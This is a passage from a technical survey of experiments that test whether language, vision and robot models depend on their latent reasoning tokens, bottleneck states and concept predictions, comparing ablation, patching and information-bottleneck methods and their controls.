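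| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

The graph results agree with those of Dilgren and Wiegreffe. The pause-token model did nearly as well as Coconut on this task, so feeding hidden vectors back added little even when the tokens were present.

On arithmetic, the necessity score is 0.78 for Coconut on GPT-2 and 0.39 for CODI. These scores measure how much the trained models depend on their latent tokens, not how much the task requires them. Without its latent tokens, Coconut got 7.7% right, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 trained to answer directly got 16.8%. Some of Coconut's loss in accuracy therefore comes from never having been trained to answer directly.

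Pause tokens show the same problem more clearly. On Llama, removing them cut accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%, a necessity score of 0.85, higher than Coconut's 0.64. Yet the removed vectors contained nothing about the question. The model may have needed the computation at those positions, or it may have failed because the format had changed. Either way, a steep drop after removing latent tokens does not show that the model was passing results from one step to the next.

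With the perturbed curriculum, removing the latent tokens unexpectedly raised GPT-2's accuracy by 8.3 points, to 39.1%. The model may have written its steps out instead, because examples from the first stage contain full written reasoning and no latent tokens. Its accuracy was close to the 41.9% of the model trained to write its reasoning. The gain therefore may not mean that the tokens were hurting accuracy. On Llama, removing them lowered accuracy slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%.

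Removing the tokens and replacing them with average vectors can give quite different results. For CODI on GPT-2, accuracy was 25.6% after removal but 10.7% with average vectors in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test. For Coconut on Llama, accuracy was 12.1% after removal and 29.9% with average vectors. The two teams used separately trained models, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that Coconut on Llama mainly needs typical vectors at those positions, and that much of the accuracy CODI on GPT-2 loses under averaging is due to spoofing.

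### Zeroing one step at a time

Removing all the tokens doesn't reveal which of them matter. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, therefore set a single latent token to zero and let the later ones recompute. Their measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the final answer changes:

Flip(t) = (number of changed answers when step t is zero) ÷ (number of questions)

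The tests covered Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B. On arithmetic, several models had flip rates of 10 to 20% or more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options, rates mostly stayed below 10%. The rates varied between steps, often peaking in the middle. They were generally higher for Coconut than for CODI, and lower for stronger base models.

A flip rate measures a step's influence on the answer, not its effect on accuracy. If zeroing a step changes ten answers out of a hundred from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right, the flip rate is 20% but accuracy stays the same. The flip rate can also miss a step's contribution if later steps make up for the loss. Zero may itself be a harmful value, so Li and colleagues compared it with five alternatives based on averages and noise. In CODI on Llama, the same steps stood out under all six,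 although the noisier replacements usually changed fewer answers.

The team also ended the reasoning early, but counted the questions for which the model had given the *correct* answer after at least one of the first k steps. On CommonsenseQA this share rose quickly and then levelled off, while on arithmetic it often kept growing up to the sixth step. This share can't fall as k increases, so lucky guesses accumulate. A model that made a new random guess after each of six steps on five-option questions would reach 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%. Stable match avoids this because a lucky answer doesn't count if the model later changes it.

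Li and colleagues zeroed step t and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the correct answer when they ended the reasoning at a later step s. In models that write out their reasoning, the effect was usually largest at the next step. In latent models it often appeared several steps later, sometimes only at the last one. They interpret this as influence that skips the steps in between. But step 1 could change step 2 in a way that doesn't alter the answer read out at step 2 and matters only at step 6. To show that the influence bypasses the middle steps, a tester would have to hold those steps at the values they have when step t isn't zeroed.

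### Search and scratchpad patterns in the controls

The original case for latent reasoning rested partly on what researchers could decode from the latent vectors. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's latent tokens on ProsQA assigned probability to several categories at once, and that this probability shifted towards the right one as the reasoning went on. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a graph one level at a time. Shen and colleagues found intermediate results of arithmetic problems in CODI's latent vectors.

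Aswal and colleagues looked for both patterns in their controls. After k latent tokens, they measured how much probability the model gave to the categories k links away from the start. Coconut showed the search pattern, but so did the pause-token model, which feeds nothing back. The perturbed Coconut on GPT-2 feeds vectors back like the ordinary one, but it showed the opposite pattern, giving less probability to the right categories at greater depth. In these models, the pattern depended on the curriculum and not on feeding vectors back.

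Dilgren and Wiegreffe have a simpler explanation than search for the narrowing probabilities. Coconut's answer may already be determined before the latent reasoning begins, since the category with the highest probability at the first latent token is usually the model's final answer.

The scratchpad pattern was no more distinctive. Aswal and colleagues passed the states at the latent positions through the output layer and checked whether the resulting tokens included the intermediate values of the worked solution. Overall, the pause-token model produced more of these values than CODI. In every model, the order of the tokens matched the order of the steps much less closely later in the solution. Attention was also a poor guide, since even an untrained GPT-2 attended strongly to inserted latent positions.

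The evidence that the vectors reflect the problem is better for arithmetic models. One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples asks how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The leading numbers they could read from Coconut's states included 30, 40 and 70, in that order. When the models answered correctly, a complete valid solution was readable in 65 to 93% of cases, if steps could also use numbers from the question. When the models were wrong, it was readable in only 24 to 36%, and solutions to other problems turned up in at most 8%.

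Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed a number in the question and checked whether the readable result changed as expected. This test confirmed a full solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to succeed in at least one of three attempts, and for 67% when each step had to succeed in all three. But model C's unused 7 would also pass this test, and they don't claim that the solutions they recover cause the answers.

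### Patching the steps and their most sensitive directions

To test whether latent tokens influence the answer, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a second question with a different answer and restored states from the original run. They based the recovery score on the KL divergence between each run's answer probabilities and those of the original run:

recovery = 1 − KL(original, patched) ÷ KL(original, corrupted)

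On the graph task, restoring the latent tokens recovered nothing in any GPT-2 model, while restoring the states at the question's positions recovered a lot. On arithmetic, restoring any single latent position had little effect, but restoring all of them together gave the strongest recovery in Coconut and CODI, even though the rest of the run came from a different question. This is hard to explain if the tokens are only placeholders.

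On Llama, it held for CODI but not for Coconut, where restoring every latent position did almost nothing on arithmetic. This fits the earlier result that average vectors lowered Coconut's accuracy on Llama by only 5.8 points. Its accuracy falls sharply without the tokens, but their contents don't seem to determine the answer. Removing the tokens would not, by itself, have revealed this difference from CODI.

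Aswal and colleagues then looked for the part of each latent token that matters most. For every question, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how small changes to the token would affect it. From these gradients they derived a set of directions B that covers 95% of their total squared size, and scaled the token's component in those directions by a factor α:

h′ = h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

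If h is (3, 4) and B is the first axis, α = 0 gives (0, 4) and α = 10 gives (30, 4). As a control, the team scaled the same number of random directions.

On arithmetic, zeroing the sensitive component lowered accuracy in all the models, but zeroing random directions had almost no effect. The influence of the latent tokens is therefore concentrated in a small part of each vector. On the graph task, zeroing the sensitive component didn't lower accuracy, which again suggests that the models don't need it. But amplifying it by factors of up to 100 changed answers in Coconut and the pause-token model significantly more often than amplifying random directions did.

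Aswal and colleagues take this as evidence that the tokens retain some influence on the graph task. The result shows that the tokens *can* influence the answer, but amplification this strong may also activate hidden pathways. In the pause-token model on Llama, the flip rate didn't change until α reached 100, when it jumped. Aswal and colleagues suspect that this jump was an effect of unnatural states.

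### Larger models

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so results from it might not apply to more capable models. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five Coconut tokens. They then swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so each model answered one question after reasoning about another.

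| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before → after swap | Coconut: accuracy before → after swap | Coconut answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are placeholders and that the models do the reasoning elsewhere. The models evidently didn't need the right tokens on these questions, but the team taught them latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, where even small models don't need it, and tested them on an exam that often requires only recall. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because a written solution to another question explicitly supports a wrong answer, so much of the damage from swapping it in is spoofing. Between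 8 and 23% of the Coconut answers did change, so the tokens had some influence even where accuracy stayed about the same.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from similar numbers, describing the first latent vectors in models of up to 8 billion parameters as "critical causal hubs". Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and keeping just the first changed 8.7%. Small edits that pushed an early vector towards the correct answer changed 21 to 24%. Like Aswal and colleagues' amplified directions, these edits show that a vector can steer the answer. The removal figures are better evidence of how much the models depend on the vectors, and by that measure nearly 90% of answers didn't depend on them.

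Another disagreement concerns models trained with reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) describes *Switch*, a model based on Qwen3-8B that learns when to start latent reasoning by producing a marker. Its developers tested it on maths problems it had solved using latent steps. According to *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), replacing the hidden vector with zeros lowered accuracy on these problems from 100% to 33.3%. Skipping the step lowered it by 19.0 points, and using a random vector of the same length lowered it by 9.5. The developers conclude that the latent step contributes to the answer.

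The test used only problems the model had already solved, so every changed answer lowered accuracy. All three figures would fit a set of just 21 problems, where random vectors made two answers wrong and skipping made four wrong. If the set was that small, skipping the step and replacing its vector differed by only two problems.

Kshirsagar found a similar order of effects in a chess model and drew the opposite conclusion. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to replace part of its written analysis with four latent tokens, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves. Kshirsagar tested the model on 100 positions before and after the reinforcement learning.

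| What fills the four latent positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector for all positions | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of typical length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

With average or random vectors in place of its latent tokens, the model played just as many legal moves as with its own, so almost all the damage from zeros is spoofing. A tester who had used only zeros would have wrongly concluded that the model can hardly play without its latent tokens. The latent vectors contained little about the position, since vectors from different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In a larger test on 1,000 positions, after reinforcement learning, removing the tokens did some harm, but replacing them with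 average or random vectors still did none.

Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights without making it depend on what the latent tokens contain. The table supports this for legal moves. The claim that reinforcement learning also made the model more robust is based mainly on the results with zeros. With zeros, the model kept 16% of its legal moves after the training and 2% before, but the number of positions with a legal move fell slightly more after the training (by 49, compared with 47 before).

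The chess model also makes it easy to be sceptical of latent reasoning. It chose the best move only 9 to 10% of the time, about as often as picking legal moves at random would, so there may have been little latent reasoning to find. The four latent tokens replaced only the first two of five sections of analysis. The model still wrote out the other three before it moved, so it could use them to work out anything the latent tokens had failed to supply.

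### Used, bypassed or a matter of degree

Zhang and colleagues treat the accuracy that remains after skipping as a sign that models bypass their latent tokens. Aswal and colleagues object that a model may use the tokens in an ordinary run and find the answer another way when they are missing. They propose asking how strongly the tokens influence the answer, and through which directions, instead of whether the model uses them.

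The objection is logically sound, since model B keeps its answer without the 7 that it normally doubles. But showing that this happens on the graph task would take evidence that the latent tokens affect the answer in ordinary runs. Restoring clean states in a corrupted run can detect a redundant route, as the OR gate showed, but restoring the latent tokens on the graph task recovered nothing. The corrupted question favours a different answer, which could hide a weak contribution from those tokens. Still, "bypassed" describes these models on the graph task better than "weakly used" does.

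On arithmetic, models depend partly on the latent tokens, at least on average. CODI on GPT-2 keeps about three fifths of its accuracy without them. This average could come from a model that depends partly on the tokens for every problem, or from one that needs them for some problems but not others. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results suggest large differences between problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, the stable match on arithmetic had a mean of 69% and a standard deviation of 32 points. To find out what distinguishes the problems where a model relies most on the tokens, researchers would need to report results by solution length as well as overall.

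Most of the models in this dispute learned latent reasoning after ordinary language training, and this may matter more than their size. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a 2026 study by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues in which models that learned latent reasoning from scratch carried out a parallel search on ProsQA, while fine-tuned models did not. A pretrained model can already answer many questions in a single pass, so it gains less from learning to use the extra steps.

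Looped models, another kind of latent reasoner, run the same layers several times over each position instead of adding new positions. The early-stopping test also applies to them. The tester runs fewer loops and records when the answer first matches the final one and when it stops changing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe mention that Lu and colleagues decoded the hidden states of one looped model and found little sign of step-by-step reasoning. Stopping the loops early would test more directly whether the model needs them.

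## Bottlenecks that force the answer through one state

The earlier tests all use a finished model, and bypasses make many of their results hard to interpret. The alternative is to build or train the model so that it has none.

### Closing the direct route

In a transformer, information moves between token positions only through attention, so a designer can close a route by preventing some positions from attending to others. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, does this in a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It places 32 learned bottleneck tokens between the tokens for the scene and the tokens for the movements. Let A(i → j) be 1 if position i may read from position j, and 0 if not. The mask sets

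A(i → j) = 0 for every action position i and every image or instruction position j

The bottleneck tokens can read the whole scene. The action tokens can read only the bottleneck tokens, each other, and a token that gives the robot's current joint positions. That token can't read the scene either, so the image can't reach the action tokens through it.

Imposing the mask from the start can make training unstable, so the developers applied it with probability min(1, t/10,000) at training step t. When the robot runs, the controller computes the bottleneck tokens once and then discards everything it stored about the images and the instruction.

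The mask ensures that any influence the camera has on the movements passes through the bottleneck tokens, but it doesn't ensure that the camera has any influence. The joint positions enter directly, and they could be enough if the robot always had to reach for the same spot. A tester would still have to overwrite the 32 tokens to find out how much the robot's success depends on them. The mask also does little to limit how much information gets through, since 32 vectors in every layer can hold a great deal.

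The task does not require this design either. A comparison model with the same data and training budget, whose action tokens could attend to the whole scene, reached a similar training loss. The bottleneck model's attention concentrated more on the object to be handled than the comparison model's did, but its overlap with that object was still only 0.124 at the end of pretraining (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.35 for the robot's own arm and gripper.

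Some designs are called bottlenecks but still let the answer draw directly on the input. *LaME* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a few reasoning tokens to a search model's input and treats their small number as an information bottleneck, but the final search vector can attend to the original input as well as to those tokens. *DRAFT* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the record of an AI agent's actions into a short latent draft, but a second component then uses both the draft and the full record to judge whether the agent acted safely.

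DRAFT averaged 91.18% accuracy over three benchmarks, compared with 63.27% for a standard light fine-tuning method. As with Coconut and CODI, the gain may come partly from the training. To find out whether the finished classifier depends on its draft, a tester would have to ablate the draft while leaving the record in place.

### Visual models that can still see the image

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, ran this kind of test on four models that answer questions about images: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. Before answering, each model produces a short block of latent tokens, which are supposed to work like a mental image. The training data include an intermediate image for each question, usually a crop of the relevant region. From this image the developers compute target latents z*, and they train the model to minimise

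L = L_text + γ × (average distance between the model's latents and z*)

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next word and γ sets the weight of the second term. Nothing stops the later words from attending to the original image.

Three tests replaced the latents with noise, with zeros, or with latents computed from a crop of an unrelated image. A fourth skipped the latents, and a fifth supplied the true latents z*. The table shows accuracy in percent on VisCoT, the main source of training data for all the models except ILVR. SFT marks a version after supervised training, and RL marks a version after further reinforcement learning.

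| Latents | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn SFT | LanteRn RL | Monet SFT | Monet RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| From an unrelated crop | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |
| True latents | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |

Most replacements changed accuracy by only a few points. The exception was Monet SFT, whose accuracy fell from 76% to 41% when zeros replaced its latents but was 78% when it skipped them. The drop was therefore due to spoofing, meaning that the zeros disrupted the model's computation, and not to the loss of information in the latents.

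Skipping can also mislead. On V*, a benchmark of small visual details, ILVR's score fell from 63% to 46% when it skipped its latents, but was 65% when zeros replaced them. On GQA, whose questions take several steps, Monet SFT's score fell from 70.2% to between 33% and 42% when its latents were skipped or replaced with noise or zeros. It scored 69.8% with latents from unrelated crops, so the vectors at those positions had to resemble latents but didn't need the right content.

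The crops are the most informative replacement because they are realistic latents that describe the wrong picture. They should lower the accuracy of any model that relies on its latents, but accuracy hardly changed.

Without its normal latents, Monet RL sometimes stopped before giving an answer in the expected format. To avoid counting these formatting failures as reasoning failures, the team added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model continue.

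Viveiros and colleagues also tested 18 combinations of model version and benchmark, and found none in which the model did significantly better with its own latents than with *every* uninformative replacement. This is weak evidence for V* and another benchmark, BLINK, which had only 191 and 265 questions, so a small effect could easily go undetected. VisCoT had 3,000 questions, enough to detect that replacing ILVR's latents with zeros lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points. But replacing them with unrelated crops raised its accuracy by 1.3 points, so ILVR didn't need the information in its latents on VisCoT.

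A parallel study, *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in Monet and a fifth model, Mirage. Replacing every latent token in Monet with the same fixed vector changed its accuracy by +0.5, −1.0 and −0.7 points on three benchmarks. After its second training stage, Mirage scored 77.0% on a route-planning task with its own latents, 77.2% with a fixed vector and 76.2% with noise. When its latents were replaced with values close to zero, its score fell to 35.5% because it began to repeat itself.

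Li and colleagues also trained a model called CapImagine to describe the intermediate image in words instead. When another model rewrote those descriptions so that they led to a wrong answer, CapImagine's accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. They see this as evidence that written descriptions have a much stronger causal effect than latent tokens. The descriptions probably do have a stronger effect, but most of this drop occurred because the rewritten ones misled the model. Another experiment gives a fairer estimate of what the descriptions contribute. When the model was trained with a placeholder instead of each description, it scored 82.7%, only about three points lower than with the original descriptions.

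### Training a model to need its latents

Even the true latents hardly helped the four models, so poor latents can't be the whole explanation. Viveiros and colleagues suspected the training data. Everything in a crop is already in the full image, so training does little to make the model use the latents.

To test this, they trained one version of LanteRn with true latents and another with pause tokens (contentless placeholders). Both scored 79%. They then blacked out the relevant region of each image but still computed the true latents from the region's original contents, so the latents were the only source of that information. The first four rows of the table are for the model trained with true latents.

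| Latents when answering | Full image | Relevant region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True latents | 79% | 75% |
| From an unrelated crop | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Pause tokens (trained separately) | 79% | 59% |

With the region hidden, the model scored 14 to 16 points lower without the true latents. The three uninformative replacements and the separately trained pause-token model gave similar scores, so spoofing can't explain much of the loss. The model could still score 59% from the question, the answer options and the rest of the image.

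Hiding part of the input is an unrealistic way to train a model that will later see whole images. The team therefore also built puzzles in which the model sees the whole image but has to transform it. Each puzzle shows a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation. The model has to apply the same rotation to another shape and choose the result from four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

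| Latents when answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True latents | 0.86 |
| The model's own | 0.33 |
| From another puzzle's intermediate image | 0.30 |
| Noise | 0.26 |
| Zeros | 0.25 |
| Pause tokens (trained separately) | 0.34 |

Here the model clearly depends on the true latents but can't produce them. With its own latents, it does no better than the pause-token model. Its own latents are nearly the same for every puzzle (average cosine similarity of 0.98), and matching them to the corresponding true latents works no better than chance.

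The measured dependence therefore varies with what the state contains. Replacing true latents with noise lowers the score by 60 points, but replacing the model's own latents lowers it by only 7. A tester who examined only ordinary runs would conclude that the model barely uses its latents, although it has learned to use good ones.

The 0.86 may also overstate how much the model reasons. In the one puzzle the paper prints in full, the intermediate image seems to be the second shape already rotated, which is the correct option without its colour. If so, the model only had to match a picture it was given to one of the four options. The result still shows that the answer depends on the latents, but not that the model can rotate a shape in its latent space.

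### Limiting the amount of information

A mask controls where information can flow. A soft bottleneck limits how much of it gets through. The usual objective comes from the information bottleneck principle of Naftali Tishby and colleagues, which looks for an intermediate state Z that maximises

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X)

Here X is the input, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable helps predict another. The first term rewards keeping information that helps predict the answer, and the second penalises all information kept about the input. A larger β makes the bottleneck narrower.

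Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, applied this idea to networks that had already been through training. Their method leaves the weights alone and mixes noise into one layer:

Z = aR + (1 − a)ε

where R is the ordinary value of a unit and ε is random noise. At a = 1 the unit passes unchanged, and at a = 0 only noise remains. For each input, the method adjusts a separate a for every unit, letting through as little information as possible while preserving the network's answer.

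The information cost of a unit is the KL divergence between the distribution of Z for this particular value of R and a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the input. Suppose the tester has standardised R to have mean 0 and variance 1, its value on this input is r, and the noise and the reference distribution are both standard normal. Then Z is normal with mean ar and standard deviation 1 − a, and the cost in nats is

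−ln(1 − a) + ((1 − a)² + a²r²)/2 − 1/2

For r = 2 and a = 0.5, the penalty is 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 ≈ 0.82 nats. It is zero at a = 0 and grows without limit as a approaches 1. The penalty is larger for an unusual value than for a typical one. With r = 0 and the same a, it is only 0.32 nats.

The formula overstates the true mutual information because the mixture of signal and noise isn't standard normal. At a = 0.5, the formula gives an average of 0.44 nats, while the true mutual information is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 nats, if R is normally distributed.

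Researchers use the amount of information each unit lets through to show which parts of an input matter. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) scores each token by adding up this amount across all the token's units. *TIB* (2026) adapts the method to models that compare images with captions, and scales the noise to each example's estimated uncertainty.

Such a score measures how much information is enough for the answer, not what the unmodified model needs or uses. Suppose a state contains the country in two places and the model reads both, but either would be enough. The method can fill one place with noise without changing the answer, so that place gets a score near zero. *Restricting the Flow* notes in a caption that the network may still use information from a blocked area when there is no noise. The amount of information measured also depends on how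 well the method has adjusted the values of a. If it stops too early, it lets through more information than the answer requires.

Designers can also apply a soft bottleneck during training. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) limits the information that attention can add to the residual stream of an image model. The model learns to work within that limit, so the result shows how much information a model trained this way needs, but an ordinary model may rely on far more.

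### Needed for the computation, but adding no information

The standard objective assumes that Z is the only route from the input to the answer. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, point out that this assumption fails for a language model's reasoning, because attention lets the model reread the question while it answers. They propose maximising

I(Z; Y | X) − β I(X; Z)

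instead. The first term now counts only what the reasoning Z adds about the answer for someone who already has the question.

Taken literally, that term is zero for any state the model computes deterministically from its input. The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. In the words of *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), what two variables together reveal about a third equals what the first reveals "plus the additional information" from the second once the first is known:

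I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X)

If Z = f(X), then X determines Z, so X and Z together carry exactly as much information about Y as X alone. The left side therefore equals I(Y; X), and I(Y; Z | X) = 0.

A state can be necessary for a model's computation even if it adds no information about the answer beyond what the question provides. Model A, for example, can get from (3 + 4) × 2 to 14 only by adding 3 and 4 to get 7, then doubling it. The 7 adds no information because the question already determines it.

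Sampling the reasoning at random doesn't change this. A model that writes out its reasoning may phrase it differently each time, but it doesn't see the correct answer while it writes, so its text can't contain anything about that answer beyond what the question determines. What Massoli and colleagues reward in practice is whether the model answers correctly after the reasoning. That depends on how useful the text is to this particular model, which has limited computation. One way to express this usefulness is

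ln q(y | x, z) − ln q(y | x)

where q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If reasoning raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the gain is ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 nats, even though the conditional mutual information is zero. Rewarding correct answers while penalising surprising tokens, Massoli and colleagues shortened the reasoning of one small model by about 24% and raised its average accuracy by 1.5 points. Much of its original text was therefore unnecessary, at least for the retrained model.

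The same distinction explains the visual experiments. Crops and rotated shapes are both functions of what the model already sees, so neither adds information. Latents made from crops don't help because the model can extract a crop's content by itself, but latents made from rotated shapes help a great deal because it can't work out the rotated shape. When the relevant region is hidden, the latents do add information, because the model can't compute them from what it sees. The fall from 75% to 59% therefore measures the loss of information, while the fall from 0.86 to about 0.25 measures the loss of a computation the model couldn't do itself.

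### Concept bottlenecks

A forced route shows that any effect of the input passes through the state. It doesn't show that the state means what its designers say it means. The clearest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first predicts a list of concepts chosen by people, such as a bird's wing colour or the shape of its beak, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone:

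image x → concepts c → answer y

If the model gets a concept wrong, a user can correct it and the answer may change.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguishes two versions. A hard concept bottleneck passes on only yes or no for each concept, while a soft one passes on the predicted probabilities. (The word "soft" here refers to these graded values, not to a penalty on information.)

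Concept probabilities can carry information that isn't in the concept labels. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true label doesn't help to distinguish them. But the model might learn to output 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Its concept predictions would all be correct and its answer would depend entirely on the concept, but the second part of the model would use the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 to identify the species.

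Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept and Ĉ is the model's representation of it. If crows and ravens are equally common, the right side is 0 and the left side is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A concept's representation can also leak information about another concept.

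Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the models. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the hard model scored 1%, exactly chance. A "label-free" model, which takes its concepts from an image-text model and passes on continuous values, scored 65.3%, almost as high as with the real concepts. A large set of continuous measurements can identify an image's class even when none of them measures the concept it is named for.

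In a second test, Park replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values. This raised the hard model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.0% to 75.1% but sharply lowered the label-free model's. Correcting the concepts should help if the second part of a model uses their meaning, but if it relies on other information carried by their exact values, the correction destroys that information.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two models with richer concept representations scored about 0.1. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but this was because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A leakage score therefore means little until the tester has confirmed that the answer goes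 through the concepts.

### Preventing leakage or accepting it

One remedy is to train the two parts of the model separately, so that the first part gets no feedback from the answer and isn't trained to encode extra information about it. Another is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Eight yes-or-no concepts are enough to label 256 classes, so they could still carry a hidden code, but there is far less room for one when the model must also predict the concepts correctly.

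Both remedies can lower accuracy. In Park's experiments, making the concepts hard lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on bird species and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. Part of the loss seems avoidable. Ordinary concept models treat concepts as independent given the image, although a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Park adds a hidden variable for typical combinations of concepts and still passes on only a yes or no for each concept. This model's accuracy on bird species was 72.4%, compared with 67.3% for the ordinary hard model and 67.5% for the soft one, and it stayed at chance with shuffled labels on CIFAR-100.

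Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that can use only those concepts can't be accurate. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model with separately trained parts got 47.6% right. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unlabelled numbers to the same concepts, got 73.3%.

The usual objection is that such a model will ignore its concepts, so correcting them no longer helps. Espinosa Zarlenga's solution is to add a training loss that measures the model's error on the answer when all the concepts have their true values. With this loss, correcting concepts improved the hybrid model's answers. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss.

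This supports using the hybrid in practice, because it is more accurate and users can still correct it, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the answer. Comparing the five largest weights shows which concepts matter most, but 500 smaller weights can together outweigh them. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an ordinary network with the extra loss but without teaching it any concepts directly. Setting chosen neurons to the true concept values improved its answers too, although those neurons weren't a bottleneck. An improvement after corrections therefore shows that the concepts can influence the answer, but not that the answer has to pass through them.

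## Controls for telling real dependence from general damage

Suppose removing 20 components from a model lowers its accuracy on addition from 90% to 30%. The model may need those components for addition, or removing any 20 components might have done as much damage, because every removal disturbs later layers. The components might also do something that all tasks depend on, in which case we would learn little about addition from the drop.

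To tell real dependence from general damage, the tester can remove a random set of components of the same size and type, remove the components that matter for a different task, or run the whole analysis on an untrained network. The random subspaces in Jiang's refit study and the pause-token models in the work on latent reasoning were controls of this kind.

### Random sets of the same size and type

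Li and Subramani build a random control into their definition of necessity. Their six tasks are addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For 1,000 examples of each task, they estimate how much patching each attention head or MLP would change the answer. The task's circuit consists of the components that rank in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They set the circuit to zero and, separately, a random set from outside it with the same number of heads and MLPs:

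necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) ÷ normal accuracy

If removing a random set in the addition example leaves accuracy at 70%, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 30) ÷ 90 ≈ 0.44. The formula from Barez and colleagues, which has no control, gives 1 − 30/90 ≈ 0.67. If removing the random set also lowers accuracy to 30%, the controlled score is 0.

The type of component matters because an MLP usually contributes more to the model's output than a single attention head. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. A random set chosen without regard to type would be almost all attention heads, and the circuit would look important by comparison.

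A good matched control isn't always available. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the two scoring methods produced an addition circuit containing about 24 of the model's 26 MLPs. Too few MLPs remain to form a control set of the same size, so the necessity score for that circuit is hard to interpret.

An ablation can cause a large drop in accuracy that is no larger than the control's. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level hidden state. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the network's activity into features. In one version trained on Sudoku, removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 29.64 percentage points, while removing 50 random features lowered it by 29.63.

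Errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction may have caused much of the damage from which Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the whole state. To remove features, they replaced the state with the reconstruction minus those features, so the errors also reached the network. In an autoencoder whose features they counted, 1,799 of 2,048 were active less than 0.1% of the time. A random 50 would include only about six that were active more often, and removing those should do little. Running the network on the reconstructed state with no features removed would show whether the errors caused the damage. Li and Subramani avoid the problem in their feature experiments by adding the reconstruction error back, so that the output changes only when they remove a feature.

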